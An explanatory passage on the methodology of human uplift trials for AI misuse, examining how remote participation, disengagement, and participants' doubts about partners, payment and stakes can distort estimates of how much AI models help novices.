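# Remote participants in human uplift trials for AI misuse: do doubts about partners, payment and stakes distort the results?

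## What a human uplift trial is and why some are run remotely

A human uplift trial estimates how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give the model to some participants, withhold it from others, and compare the results. The method comes from randomised controlled trials in medicine, and researchers have applied it to programmers, lawyers and students. They also use it to estimate whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. The participants in a misuse trial, called proxy participants, are law-abiding recruits who stand in for malicious users. They work on a safe task that resembles part of the dangerous one.

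"Uplift" has no settled meaning. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, point out that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance as uplift, while Britain's AI Security Institute has reserved the term for harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another, with no people involved. In a trial, uplift is the difference between people's performance with the model and their performance without it, which can be zero or negative.

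### From recruitment to score

In a harmless, invented example, a team wants to know whether a chatbot helps beginners work out how to repair a stopped pendulum clock. It recruits 120 adults who have never repaired a clock, and a computer randomly assigns sixty to a treatment arm and sixty to a control arm. Because the assignment is random, neither group has a systematic advantage in handiness, patience or experience with chatbots. The treatment arm may use the chatbot and ordinary internet search, while the control arm has only search, with AI summaries switched off. Everyone sees the same photographs of the clock and has four hours to write a diagnosis and a repair plan.

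Two clockmakers then mark the plans out of 20, using criteria the team set beforehand. They don't know which arm each plan came from, and this blind grading keeps their opinions of AI from affecting the marks. If the treatment arm averages 12 points and the control arm averages 8, the uplift is 4 points, or a ratio of 1.5. The team reports the uplift with a margin of error that reflects how far chance alone could have moved the figure.

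Participants cannot be blinded, because they know whether they have a chatbot and, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, there is no placebo for a language model. Some of a measured gain may therefore come from what participants expect of the tool. Researchers must also choose what the control arm may use, and that choice sets the baseline for measuring uplift. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who run these trials and found that some allow the control arm only basic search, while others allow human experts or alternative software. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend adding a condition in which the model does the task alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether participants contributed anything or merely passed on the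 model's answer.

Real trials follow the same steps on a larger scale. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices on site in a working laboratory over eight weeks. All of them had four hours of training in using language models before random assignment. They worked on laptops supplied by the study, and the team blocked AI sites for the control arm on both the device and the network. Zhang and colleagues set written and coding problems, allowed up to 13 hours for the longest, and told control participants to search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI overview.

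### What the results decide

AI companies have written uplift into their safety commitments. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create biological threats, and Anthropic to tracking whether its models "significantly help" people deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Counterfactual" assistance lets a person do something they could not do without the model. Anthropic found notable uplift on a bioweapons-acquisition task in its own trials, and Zhang and colleagues report that this contributed to the stricter safety level the company gave Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

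Governments use this evidence less directly. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. These evaluations can include uplift trials. Paskov and colleagues warn that a weak trial can create false confidence in a model or trigger obligations that the model's real risk does not justify.

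Testing the model by itself would be much cheaper. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which a developer can run on a new model in hours and repeat at will. But no novice takes part, so the score doesn't show whether a novice would think to ask the right question, would notice a wrong answer, or could carry out a correct one. It also includes no comparison with what the novice could have found by searching. Red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful output from a model, usually stops once the output appears, so it doesn't answer these questions either.

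In these trials, high benchmark scores did not consistently translate into uplift. The models that Hong and colleagues supplied had done well on biology benchmarks, yet 5.2% of the people who had them completed the core laboratory workflow, against 6.6% of those with search alone, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues found large gains in accuracy on computer-based tasks, but models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. The laboratory result applies to models from mid-2025, not to current ones. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, on points where 2026 models are more accurate.

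Researchers don't yet know how closely benchmark scores track laboratory ability. A $3.4 million grant, described in UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, funds research on this question. Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a statistical model fitted to earlier trials. This would reduce the number of trials needed, but researchers would still have to run enough to fit the statistical model.

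### Why trials go remote

Trials with people can take months to plan, run and analyse, and the models change in the meantime. The laboratory trial offered each participant 39 four-hour sessions, or nearly 24,000 hours of supervised bench time for all 153 people. When a newer model appears, the researchers need new participants to repeat the experiment.

Most trials are also small. The best picture of current practice comes from Paskov and colleagues, who approached 53 specialists in July and August 2025 and interviewed 16 of them. The interviews covered 16 trials with a median of 110 participants. The smallest had fewer than 20 and the largest nearly 5,000, but only three exceeded 1,000. Fifteen of the trials were randomised comparisons of people with and without a language model. Six concerned biology, and seven aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse. Researchers mostly recruited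 by convenience, taking people they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct outreach. The interviewees were a narrow group, found partly through one another's recommendations. Nearly all were based in the United States, and only one represented an AI company. Three of the 16 trials will probably never be made public, so interviews are one of the few ways to learn about them. The published breakdown does not separate remote trials from on-site ones.

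A median of 110 participants means about 55 per arm. By the usual standards of statistical power, a trial of that size can reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation and will often miss anything smaller. Halving the detectable difference takes four times as many people, which for an on-site trial means more rooms, staff and time.

Recruiting participants online can reduce both the time and the money a study takes. Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The online laboratory*, repeated three classic behavioural experiments and ran a wage experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small computer tasks for pay. Each study took under 48 hours and cost on average less than a dollar per participant. Pay has risen since then, but recruitment is still fast. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on AI literacy and persuasion, recruited 313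 American adults through the platform Prolific on 10 and 11 December 2025, at $12 an hour. A trial that needs ten hours of concentrated work from each person will cost more and fill more slowly than these short studies, though it still won't need a physical site.

Remote recruitment also reaches people who do not live near a laboratory. In the on-site biology trial, 81% of the novices were undergraduates. An online trial can recruit older people and people from other countries and occupations, or search a large pool for people with a specific skill such as programming. However, remote misuse trials cannot test anything that requires the experimenters' equipment, so they are limited to planning, writing, coding, persuasion and similar work on a screen.

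Experimenters have much less control over a remote trial. On site, staff can check who has arrived, see that the same person comes back the next day, and keep other tools out. The team running the laboratory trial had blocked AI on every machine, and only 4 of the 76 people in the control arm reported using any for the study. Zhang and colleagues logged all model use on their own platform but could not rule out that participants used AI elsewhere.

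Participants who share a room also hear the instructions read aloud, know that everyone else has heard them, and can ask questions. If the task involves a partner, they can see that other people are present. It is hard to predict how much this changes their behaviour. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) brought in 88 student volunteers and assigned some to use a language model, aiming to train a detector of AI-written survey answers on the results. It concluded that the controlled, in-person environment differed from real crowdsourcing platforms.

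### Who the remote participants are

"Remote" covers at least three arrangements, and they do not carry the same risks.

Researchers recruit anonymous crowdworkers through platforms such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific. The researcher sees an account, some self-reported details and perhaps an approval record, and the worker may know only the researcher's user name. Each therefore has reason to be suspicious of the other. A worker who leaves halfway loses only a small fee.

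Vetted contractors work under their own names, usually after an interview, a skills test or an identity check. Horton and colleagues recommended oDesk and Elance, the freelance markets of their day, to researchers worried about identity, because workers there were easier to verify and contact. A contractor who hopes for further work has a reputation to protect and some evidence that the client pays, which makes certain doubts less likely. But contractors still work remotely, and one with a deadline may be as tempted as anyone else to use a forbidden tool.

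Known volunteers who take part from home are students, colleagues or members of a partner organisation whom the researchers could telephone. They may or may not be paid. They have little reason to doubt that the study is genuine, but they are less varied, and they may know one another well enough to discuss the study with each other.

A single trial can use different arrangements for different participants. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, most of the people who did the written tasks were in-person staff paid by the hour, while a separate group with programming experience did the coding tasks. Evidence about distrustful crowdworkers therefore does not automatically apply to every trial described as remote.

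### Three kinds of validity, two kinds of stakes

Internal validity is how correctly a trial measures the effect among its own participants. Contamination occurs if, for example, twenty people in the control arm of the clock trial secretly consult a chatbot on their phones. The control average will then probably rise, the gap between the arms will narrow, and the trial will understate how much the chatbot helped these 120 people.

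External validity is the degree to which the effect carries over to other people and settings. Even if the clock trial were faultless, its result could be wrong for an antique dealer with a month to spare and a strong reason to succeed. This problem is especially serious in misuse trials because nobody can recruit the actual attackers, and the participants who stand in for them differ in both motive and circumstances.

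A trial has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. The clockmakers mark written plans, but the team wants to know whether beginners could get the clock running, and a fluent plan may score higher than a clumsy one that would work.

Running a trial remotely can affect internal, external and construct validity differently. Loss of supervision threatens internal validity, while a more varied pool of participants may improve external validity. Construct validity suffers if a team replaces a hands-on task with a written one so that participants can do it at home. The setting effect is the change in measured uplift caused by running the same trial remotely instead of on site. It is narrower than any of these kinds of validity. It concerns the gap between the arms' scores, which can stay the same even when every remote participant scores lower.

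People who call for trials with "real stakes" may mean either of two things. Money stakes are what a participant can earn or lose through performance, such as a $50 bonus for the best repair plan. Experimenters control these stakes, but Paskov and colleagues observe that a performance bonus gives the control arm a reason to cheat as well as imitating real motivation. Zhang and colleagues relied on the reverse argument, that staff on a flat hourly wage had little to gain from breaking the rules.

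Consequence stakes are the injury, arrest or harm to victims that a real attacker would face or cause, and no ethical trial can reproduce them. In *The Online Laboratory*, an early draft of the 2011 paper, Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2010) conceded that experimental decisions are usually weak imitations of real ones, which tend to involve higher stakes, more complexity and more time. This is true both in a laboratory and online, so the absence of danger limits all uplift trials. It counts against remote trials in particular only if people at home respond to it differently from people in a supervised room. Money stakes depend more clearly on the setting, because a bonus motivates only participants who believe they will receive it.

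### The standing worries about web experiments

Horton and colleagues listed what could go wrong in online experiments. Participants may not believe what the experimenter says about payment or about who the other participants are. One person may use several accounts to take part more than once, or several people may share an account and do different portions of the work. People can leave once they see their assigned condition, and if one arm is more tedious than the other, the two arms will lose different kinds of people. Workers can discuss a study on public forums. Nobody is on hand to answer questions, and participants can't verify that the others received the same instructions. Horton and colleagues nonetheless argued that online experiments can be as valid as laboratory ones. Their replications matched the classic findings, and they proposed remedies for most of these problems, including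 platforms that hold the payment in escrow, comprehension questions, and a dull but well-paid opening task that discourages quitting. They also thought automated respondents were trivially easy to detect in anything longer than a yes-or-no question, but they wrote this more than a decade before chatbots could write the answers.

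## How participants' doubts change the uplift estimate

Most of these problems can affect both arms of a trial. A participant who doubts that the payment will arrive may stop trying with or without a chatbot. The resulting drop in performance usually doesn't cancel out when researchers compare the arms. Its effect on the uplift estimate depends on what a participant who has stopped trying can still achieve in each arm, and on how the researchers express uplift.

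### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Even after a team has defined uplift, chosen a task and scored it, at least three figures can be called uplift.

Suppose people in the control arm answer 5% of questions correctly and people in the treatment arm answer 17% correctly, roughly the accuracies in Zhang and colleagues' trial. The difference is 12 percentage points, and the ratio is 17/5, or 3.4. The odds are the number of correct answers per incorrect answer, which is 5/95 (0.053) in the control arm and 17/83 (0.205) in the treatment arm. The odds ratio is the second divided by the first, or about 3.9.

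Readers easily mistake one of these measures for another. The headline figure from that trial, 4.16, is an odds ratio from a statistical model, but the abstract describes it with the phrase "more accurate", so a reader could take it for a simple ratio and expect a 5% success rate to become 21%. The two measures are nearly equal when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common. Success rates of 1% and 2% give a ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02, while rates of 20% and 50% give a ratio of 2.5 and an odds ratio of 4.

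Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio U = (human with AI) / (human alone) as the standard measure of uplift. U has no units, so researchers can use it to compare a trial scored in points with one scored in completed tasks. In the public misuse trials that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, reported values of U range from 0.94 to 2.5. But U doesn't show the absolute size of a gain, since it is 5 whether success rises from 0.1% to 0.5% or from 10% to 50%.

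The recommended AI-alone condition allows a second comparison, which shows whether people with the AI score higher than both people alone and the AI alone. The comparison divides the score of people with the AI by the higher of the other two scores.

### Why a shared loss of effort does not cancel

Giving up can be perfectly rational. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out. Suppose the person would be right 70% of the time by working and the AI is right 60% of the time. Being right instead of wrong is worth 10 cents, and the effort feels like a cost of 2 cents. Working adds 10 percentage points to the chance of being right, which is worth 1 cent, so it isn't worth doing. In general, the person accepts the AI's answer when

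P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the working human are right, λ is the cost of effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. With these numbers the person would accept any AI that is right at least 50% of the time.

The model assumes that payment is certain, but it can easily include doubt. Someone who sees a 50% chance of being paid values the 10 cents at 5, and would then accept an AI that is right only 30% of the time. Holstein and colleagues' experiment supports the basic mechanism, since participants accepted far fewer AI answers without trying the problem when a bonus rewarded solving it themselves. The control arm has no AI answer to accept, so the same doubtful participant will skim a few search results, guess, or leave the answer box nearly empty.

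A simple model shows what this does to a trial. Let s be the share of participants in each arm who disengage. Engaged participants succeed at rate p_C in the control arm and p_T in the treatment arm, and disengaged participants succeed at rates d_C and d_T. Assume that the people who disengage would otherwise have done as well as everyone else. The true difference is then p_T − p_C, and the trial records

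control rate = (1 − s) × p_C + s × d_C

treatment rate = (1 − s) × p_T + s × d_T

Subtracting one from the other gives

observed difference = (1 − s) × (p_T − p_C) + s × (d_T − d_C)

The observed difference is therefore correct only if the gap between the arms is as wide among disengaged participants as among engaged ones, which random assignment does not make likely.

In this example, the true success rates are 20% in the control arm and 50% in the treatment arm, 40% of each arm disengages, and disengaged people in the control arm always fail. The table shows how the estimated uplift varies with how often disengaged people in the treatment arm succeed.

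| Disengaged people with AI succeed | Control arm | Treatment arm | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody disengages | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 0% of the time | 12% | 30% | 18 points | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 15% of the time | 12% | 36% | 24 points | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 45% of the time | 12% | 48% | 36 points | 4.0 | 6.8 |

If disengaged participants always fail, the difference between the arms' success rates shrinks from 30 points to 18, but the ratio stays the same because both rates fall by the same proportion. If those in the treatment arm can instead paste the question into the chatbot and succeed 45% of the time, the difference and the ratio are both too high, almost entirely because the control arm's success rate falls from 20% to 12% while the treatment arm's barely changes. If pasting works 15% of the time, the difference understates the true uplift and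 the ratio overstates it, so two teams using different measures on the same data could disagree about the direction of the error.

Disengaged participants can make uplift look smaller or larger, depending on whether the model's help replaces their effort or depends on it. A chatbot's instructions for a laboratory procedure are little use to someone who won't follow them carefully, so disengagement will tend to hide uplift on laboratory tasks. On a written question, disengaged participants may still score well by copying the chatbot's answer, while those without a chatbot do worse, which exaggerates uplift. Remote trials rely on written and other screen-based tasks, so exaggerated uplift is the greater worry for them if the model's own answers are good.

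Models alone often outscore novices who use them. On one molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' trial, the best model alone scored 0.492 and novices using models scored 0.253. On another set of biology questions, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. A participant who pasted in the question and copied out the reply might have beaten the participants who were trying. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, novices using models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211, so copying would probably have lowered the score. The error in the uplift estimate can therefore change sign between tasks within one trial. An AI-alone condition gives a rough estimate of d_T, the score available to someone who makes no effort, which is a reason to include one beyond those Vaccaro and colleagues give.

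Disengagement can produce a measured uplift even when the model doesn't make engaged people more accurate. For example, engaged people might succeed at a task 45% of the time with or without the model, and pasting the model's answer might also succeed 45% of the time. If 40% of each arm disengages, and those in the control arm all fail, the control arm scores 27%, the treatment arm scores 45%, and the measured uplift is 18 points. This is a real effect, because the model has saved unmotivated people some work, but it is weak evidence of how much the model would help a determined attacker.

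Paying participants according to their answers can change the measured effect of AI access. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about obscure visual details in films and let some of them consult AI advice that was deliberately wrong nearly every time. Some participants gained or lost 10 cents on each answer, and others had nothing at stake. In an experiment with 843 people, stakes raised accuracy from 11% to 16% among those with AI access and made no real difference among those without it (28% and 27%). The measured harm from AI access therefore shrank from 17 percentage points to 11. Participants also consulted the AI less when money was at stake, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3.

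The pattern was different in an earlier experiment in the series, with 812 people, where stakes raised accuracy by similar amounts in both groups, from 10% to 17% with AI and from 28% to 33% without. The difference hardly changed, from −18 points to −16, but the ratio rose from 0.36 to 0.52. So a distortion that cancels out in the difference can still affect the ratio. Because the advice was wrong by design, these experiments can't show the direction of the error with a good model. People with little at stake relied on the AI more, which would have raised their scores if the advice had been accurate.

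### When the arms differ in effort or dropout

So far the same share of people has disengaged in each arm. But participants know which arm they are in, which can affect their motivation. Kelly and colleagues describe two opposite reactions in the control arm. People without the AI may feel short-changed and try less (resentful demoralisation), or they may try harder to prove that they can manage without it (compensatory rivalry). Access to the AI may also make the task more engaging for the treatment arm.

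In the earlier example, the true success rates are 20% in the control arm and 50% in the treatment arm. If disengaged participants always fail, and half of the control arm but only a fifth of the treatment arm gives up, the rates become 10% and 40%. The difference is still 30 points, but the ratio rises from 2.5 to 4. If rivalry instead reduces disengagement in the control arm to a fifth, while two-fifths of the treatment arm coasts, the rates are 16% and 30%, and the difference falls to 14 points. Both reactions can occur in a remote trial, and average effort across the whole sample would not reveal either.

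Some participants quit altogether. Suppose each arm starts with 100 people, and 50 would succeed with AI and 20 without it. If 25 control participants who would have failed quit, the control success rate rises from 20% to 27% (20 out of 75), and the estimated uplift falls from 30 points to 23. Losing weak control participants therefore makes the AI look less useful, although Kelly and colleagues give a similar case, in which the control participants who struggle most drop out, as an example of an inflated AI effect. The effect would be inflated if capable control participants left instead, perhaps because they had better-paid work to do.

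Dropout can differ widely between the arms of a trial. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers asked people to stop using AI assistants, and 85.9% of the treatment arm completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control arm. Dropout is more even in other trials, such as *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which recruited online. Its first study lost about 1% of each arm after random assignment. Its second lost 7.9% of the control arm and 10.3% and 11.6% of the two arms that received warnings. The researchers found limited evidence that dropout depended on the arm, and the result of their main analysis was nearly identical when they excluded the arm that had lost the most people.

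The usual protection is intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their assigned arm. In a trial scored by success or failure, researchers can count those who leave as failures. Hong and colleagues did this for the 25 people who left their laboratory trial early or missed too many sessions. On the cell culture task, the treatment arm then succeeded 1.25 times as often as the control arm (p = 0.059). Among regular attenders, the ratio was 1.28 (p = 0.025). The two estimates are nearly the same, but only the second is statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level.

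Counting participants who leave as failures preserves the randomized comparison, but doubt can still distort the results. A capable person who quits because the payment looks suspicious is counted as unable to do the task. In the model above, that person is a disengaged participant with a success rate of zero.

### When almost nobody in the control arm succeeds

Misuse trials often set tasks that few novices can complete, so a few participants' results can change the ratio a lot. In the laboratory trial, only nine people completed the core workflow, four with language models and five without, which gives a ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If two of the five successful control participants had failed, the ratio would have been 1.3.

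When nobody in the control arm succeeds, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model lets people do something they couldn't do before and deserves the closest scrutiny. That reading is sound if the true control rate is zero, but in a small trial zero successes may be luck, and disengagement makes this more likely. With 100 control participants and a true success rate of 2%, there is a 13% chance that none succeeds. If 40% of them stop trying, the success rate falls to 1.2% and the chance that none succeeds rises to 30%.

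The difference is steadier in such cases, though it can look reassuringly small. Intermediate results give researchers more information than final successes alone. Hong and colleagues divided the laboratory tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the treatment arm than of the control arm completed the step. A model that pooled all five tasks estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

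### Missed dangers, false alarms and null results

Underestimating uplift can do more harm than overestimating it. An overestimate may lead a developer to restrict a model unnecessarily, which it can reverse later, or to pay for another trial. An underestimate may lead to the release of a model that helps someone carry out an attack. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want uplift trials to put avoiding underestimates ahead of avoiding false discoveries, the reverse of the usual priority in behavioural science.

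They recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, for example U = 5, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it (the trial's statistical power) at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Many behavioural studies use 80% power, and going from 80% to 95% takes about two-thirds more participants. They also advise against strict corrections for testing several outcomes at once, because these can hide a real danger, and ask researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected results.

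By contrast, Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Their guidelines cover all trials of AI, including productivity studies, where a false positive may do more harm than a missed effect. For misuse trials, Vaccaro and colleagues have the stronger argument. A team could follow both recommendations, but keeping 95% power at the 0.005 threshold requires about 50% more participants.

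Doubtful participants can also reduce a trial's statistical power below what the researchers planned. By the standard approximation, a trial with about 60 people per arm has a 95% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 50%. If 40% of both arms disengage and fail, the rates become 12% and 30%, and the chance of detecting the difference drops to about 70%. Restoring the 95% chance would take about 127 people per arm.

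A non-significant result may therefore mean that the model adds nothing, or that the trial was too small or noisy to detect what it adds, so it is not evidence of safety. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, far above those they observed. They later calculated that, at the control arm's actual rate, their trial had a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

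Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing to support a claim of safety. Researchers state in advance which effects would be too small to matter, then use two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out effects on either side of that range. For example, the confidence interval for the laboratory result excludes a fivefold increase in completing the workflow with mid-2025 models, but it doesn't exclude a doubling. Whether that is reassuring depends on which increase would be dangerous, which the team has to decide before seeing the data.

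Even a convincing null result applies only to the task and the people in the trial. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, a paper on the same 16 interviews described above, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) quote a researcher who warns that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on others. They add that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour, which an average can conceal.

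Equivalence tests and larger samples address random error but don't correct for disengagement, which shifts the estimate by the same amount however many people take part. Suppose a developer accepts any uplift below 20 points, and the true uplift is 30, but disengagement has reduced the observed difference to 18. A small trial will probably be inconclusive. A trial with several thousand people per arm, which is easiest to run online, can put the whole confidence interval below 20, and the developer would then wrongly judge the model safe.

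## Doubt that the partner is a real person

Participants who work hard throughout a trial can still distort the result if they suspect that their partner in a task is a computer program or one of the researchers. They may then be responding to a situation the researchers did not intend. The clearest evidence comes from a game about lending money to strangers.

### What a doubter trusts in the trust game

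In a trust game, two strangers each start with some money. The first can send money to the second, and the experimenter multiplies the amount sent. The second player then decides how much to return, and may keep everything. Both can end up with more than they started with. But if both care only about money, the second returns nothing, and the first foresees this and sends nothing. In practice, first players usually send something and, on average, get back roughly what they sent.

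In Eckel and Wilson's version (*Is trust a risky decision?*, 2004), each player earned 10 laboratory dollars, worth 5 US dollars, for filling in a survey. The first player could only keep all 10 or lend all 10. A loan doubled to 20, and the second player chose how to split it, in steps of 2.50.

Suppose the first player isn't sure that the second player exists. Let q be the first player's estimate of the chance that the partner is real, h the amount they expect a real partner to return, and e the amount they expect back if the researchers control the other side. A first player who wants to maximise expected earnings will lend if

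q × h + (1 − q) × e > 10

For example, a player deciding whether to lend 10 might expect 8 back from a stranger and 12 from a university research team, which has little reason to cheat its volunteers. If the player is certain that the partner is real, they expect to get 8 back, so they keep the money. If they think the chance that the partner is real is below one half, they expect more than 10 back on average, so they lend. Their opinion of strangers is the same in both cases, but the experimenter would record the first decision as distrust and the second as trust.

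### Doubt in two linked laboratories

Eckel and Wilson ran ten sessions with 232 people, half in a laboratory in Virginia and half in one in Texas. Each person played once, over the internet, with someone at the other site. Experimenters at both sites read out brief instructions, answered questions and kept a telephone line open between the sites. They deceived nobody, and every partner was real. All participants knew their partner was in "Virginia" or "Houston". Some also learned the partner's sex and a few tastes, such as a favourite colour, and others saw a photograph.

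Many of the first players nevertheless doubted that they had a real partner.

| What the first player knew about the partner | First players | Doubted the partner was real | Made the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 23 | 43.5% | 95.7% |
| Location, sex and a few tastes | 24 | 58.3% | 79.2% |
| Location and a photograph | 69 | 28.5% | 78.3% |

Across all three groups, nearly four in ten first players doubted that their partner was a real person, and the doubters were more likely to lend. Eckel and Wilson estimated this effect with a probit regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, that controlled for the player's sex, ethnicity, attitude to risk and knowledge about the partner. The coefficient on doubt was 1.12 (p = 0.023). An effect of that size raises a 75% chance of lending to about 96%, with a margin of error from 80% to almost 100%. Eckel and Wilson interpreted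 this as the doubters deciding whether to trust the experimenters.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Eckel and Wilson did not assign doubt at random. Something else may explain both the doubt and the lending. For instance, someone who didn't take the exercise seriously might doubt the partner and lend freely. Only 21 of the 116 first players refused to lend, which leaves little data for estimating the effect of doubt. Eckel and Wilson also used doubt to explain why people who knew least about their partners lent most, but the table fits that explanation poorly. The players who learned a few personal details doubted most, yet they lent less than those who knew only the location.

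Their main question was whether people who like risk are more willing to trust. The results were qualitatively the same when they repeated the analysis with only the players who believed the partner was real. Doubt can therefore raise the overall rate of lending but may leave some comparisons unchanged. In companion work, Eckel and Wilson developed and tested a way to convince participants that the partner was real, and concluded that sceptical participants trust too much.

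Doubt can also make people less willing to send money. In *Trust in Second Life* (2010), the economist Duffy describes joining a trust game in an online virtual world. No other characters were present, and Duffy wondered whether the second player was real and had seen the same instructions, and whether the researchers were playing both sides. Duffy sent nothing, kept the equivalent of 38 US cents, and left before answering the final questions. An economist who knows the game's theoretical solution might have sent nothing anyway. But a participant who expects the researchers to keep the money has a good reason not to send it. In that case, e is smaller than h in the formula, and doubt reduces lending.

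### Crowdworkers with invented partners

Crowdworkers seem more willing to accept that a partner is real. In four experiments published in 2013, two psychologists recruited 310 workers on Mechanical Turk and told many of them that the website was connecting them to another participant, who did not exist. The site displayed waiting messages for a fixed number of seconds, then either showed a decision the psychologists had written in advance or asked the worker to make one.

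In two experiments, many workers gave up money because they thought they had a partner, who did not in fact exist. The first was a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Workers who thought they had a partner gave away $0.97 of $3 on average, close to the usual share in laboratory experiments. Workers who knew that nobody would receive the money gave away $0.36. In the second, workers could accept 25 cents out of $5 or reject the offer and leave both sides with nothing. When they thought a person had made the offer, 42% accepted it, compared with 77% when they thought a computer had.

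Only one worker expressed suspicion about the partner when the psychologists asked what the study was about, but 21% did when asked whether anything had seemed odd. The main effect was stronger among suspicious workers in two of the experiments and weaker in the other two, so suspicion had no consistent influence.

These findings are compatible with Eckel and Wilson's. A worker who thinks a partner is probably real still has most of the usual reasons to share, so average behaviour can look normal even if a substantial minority has doubts. There were also only a few dozen suspicious workers across the four tasks, too few to rule out a sizeable effect of suspicion. Generosity alone is also poor evidence that workers believe a partner is real, because in the last experiment they gave $1.52 out of $5 to a partner they knew was a computer, about the same share that people in laboratories give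 to one another.

### The same volunteers in a laboratory and online

*Social preferences in the online laboratory* (Hergueux and Jacquemet, 2012) compared remote participants with on-site ones, which the linked-laboratory and crowdworker experiments did not do. Volunteers from the subject pool of a Paris university signed up for a time slot without knowing where they would take part. The researchers then allocated them by order of registration to a laboratory (180 took part) or to the internet (202 took part). Both groups used the same web pages and played for the same amounts of money.

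In the later sessions, Hergueux and Jacquemet asked participants how confident they were that they were interacting with other people. The online group's average rating was 0.07 points higher, which is well within chance (p = 0.58, from 265 answers). These figures imply a margin of error from 0.17 points lower to 0.30 points higher, which is compatible with a small difference between the groups but not a large one. The groups' confidence in being paid did not differ significantly either.

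These results show that the two groups had similar levels of belief, but both levels could have been low. They also suggest that seeing other participants in the room does little to reassure people. Eckel and Wilson's doubters were also in a supervised laboratory. Bringing participants on site may therefore not remove doubt about a partner, especially a partner who is somewhere else.

The software matched the online participants in Paris with the stored decisions of people who had already finished the experiment, so their partners were human but not playing live. This is enough for a game in which each side makes one decision. A task that requires conversation needs a partner who can reply live, and participants may find such a partner harder to believe in.

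The two groups reported similar beliefs but behaved differently. Players started each decision below with €10. The last column gives the difference to expect if online players had more doubts and trusted the researchers to return their money.

| Decision | Laboratory | Online | Expected if online players doubted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount given in the dictator game | €1.62 | €3.36 | Less online |
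| Amount sent in the trust game | €3.54 | €4.45 | More online |
| Average amount returned in the trust game | €3.85 | €6.29 | Less online |

Doubt could explain the larger amounts sent in the trust game, but not the other two differences, because players have no obvious reason to give or return money to someone they think doesn't exist. Online participants also finished about four minutes sooner, but this doesn't explain the gap in the dictator game, which was still €1.78 after Hergueux and Jacquemet adjusted for decision time, country of birth and how calm the participants' surroundings were. They suggested that people bring habits of trust from other online dealings, where contracts are hard to enforce, but they didn't design the experiment to test this.

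The version published in 2015, also called *Social preferences in the online laboratory*, emphasised that results in the online and laboratory settings were broadly similar, and noted that all the differences in size were towards greater generosity online. For an uplift trial, such a difference matters mainly if it changes the gap between the arms. The Paris experiment cannot show whether it does, because none of the participants received help from an AI model.

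### Why doubt is more reasonable now

Participants have good reason to suspect that a partner isn't real, because researchers do invent partners. Experimental economists forbid deception to protect participants' willingness to believe the instructions in other researchers' experiments, which *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008) describes as a public good. A team that deceives its participants gets a convenient experiment, but those participants may be less willing to believe later teams. The paper tested whether this harm occurs by deceiving some participants. Psychology has no such rule, and on a crowdsourcing platform the same person can take part in an economics experiment one day and a psychology experiment the next.

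The practice continues on the platforms that a remote uplift trial might use. In *Effects of maximum and minimum offers on reciprocity and trust perceptions*, researchers led people on Prolific to believe that they were playing a trust game with another user in real time, when the partner was a computer program. The researchers added false loading screens and varied how long the partner seemed to spend on each decision.

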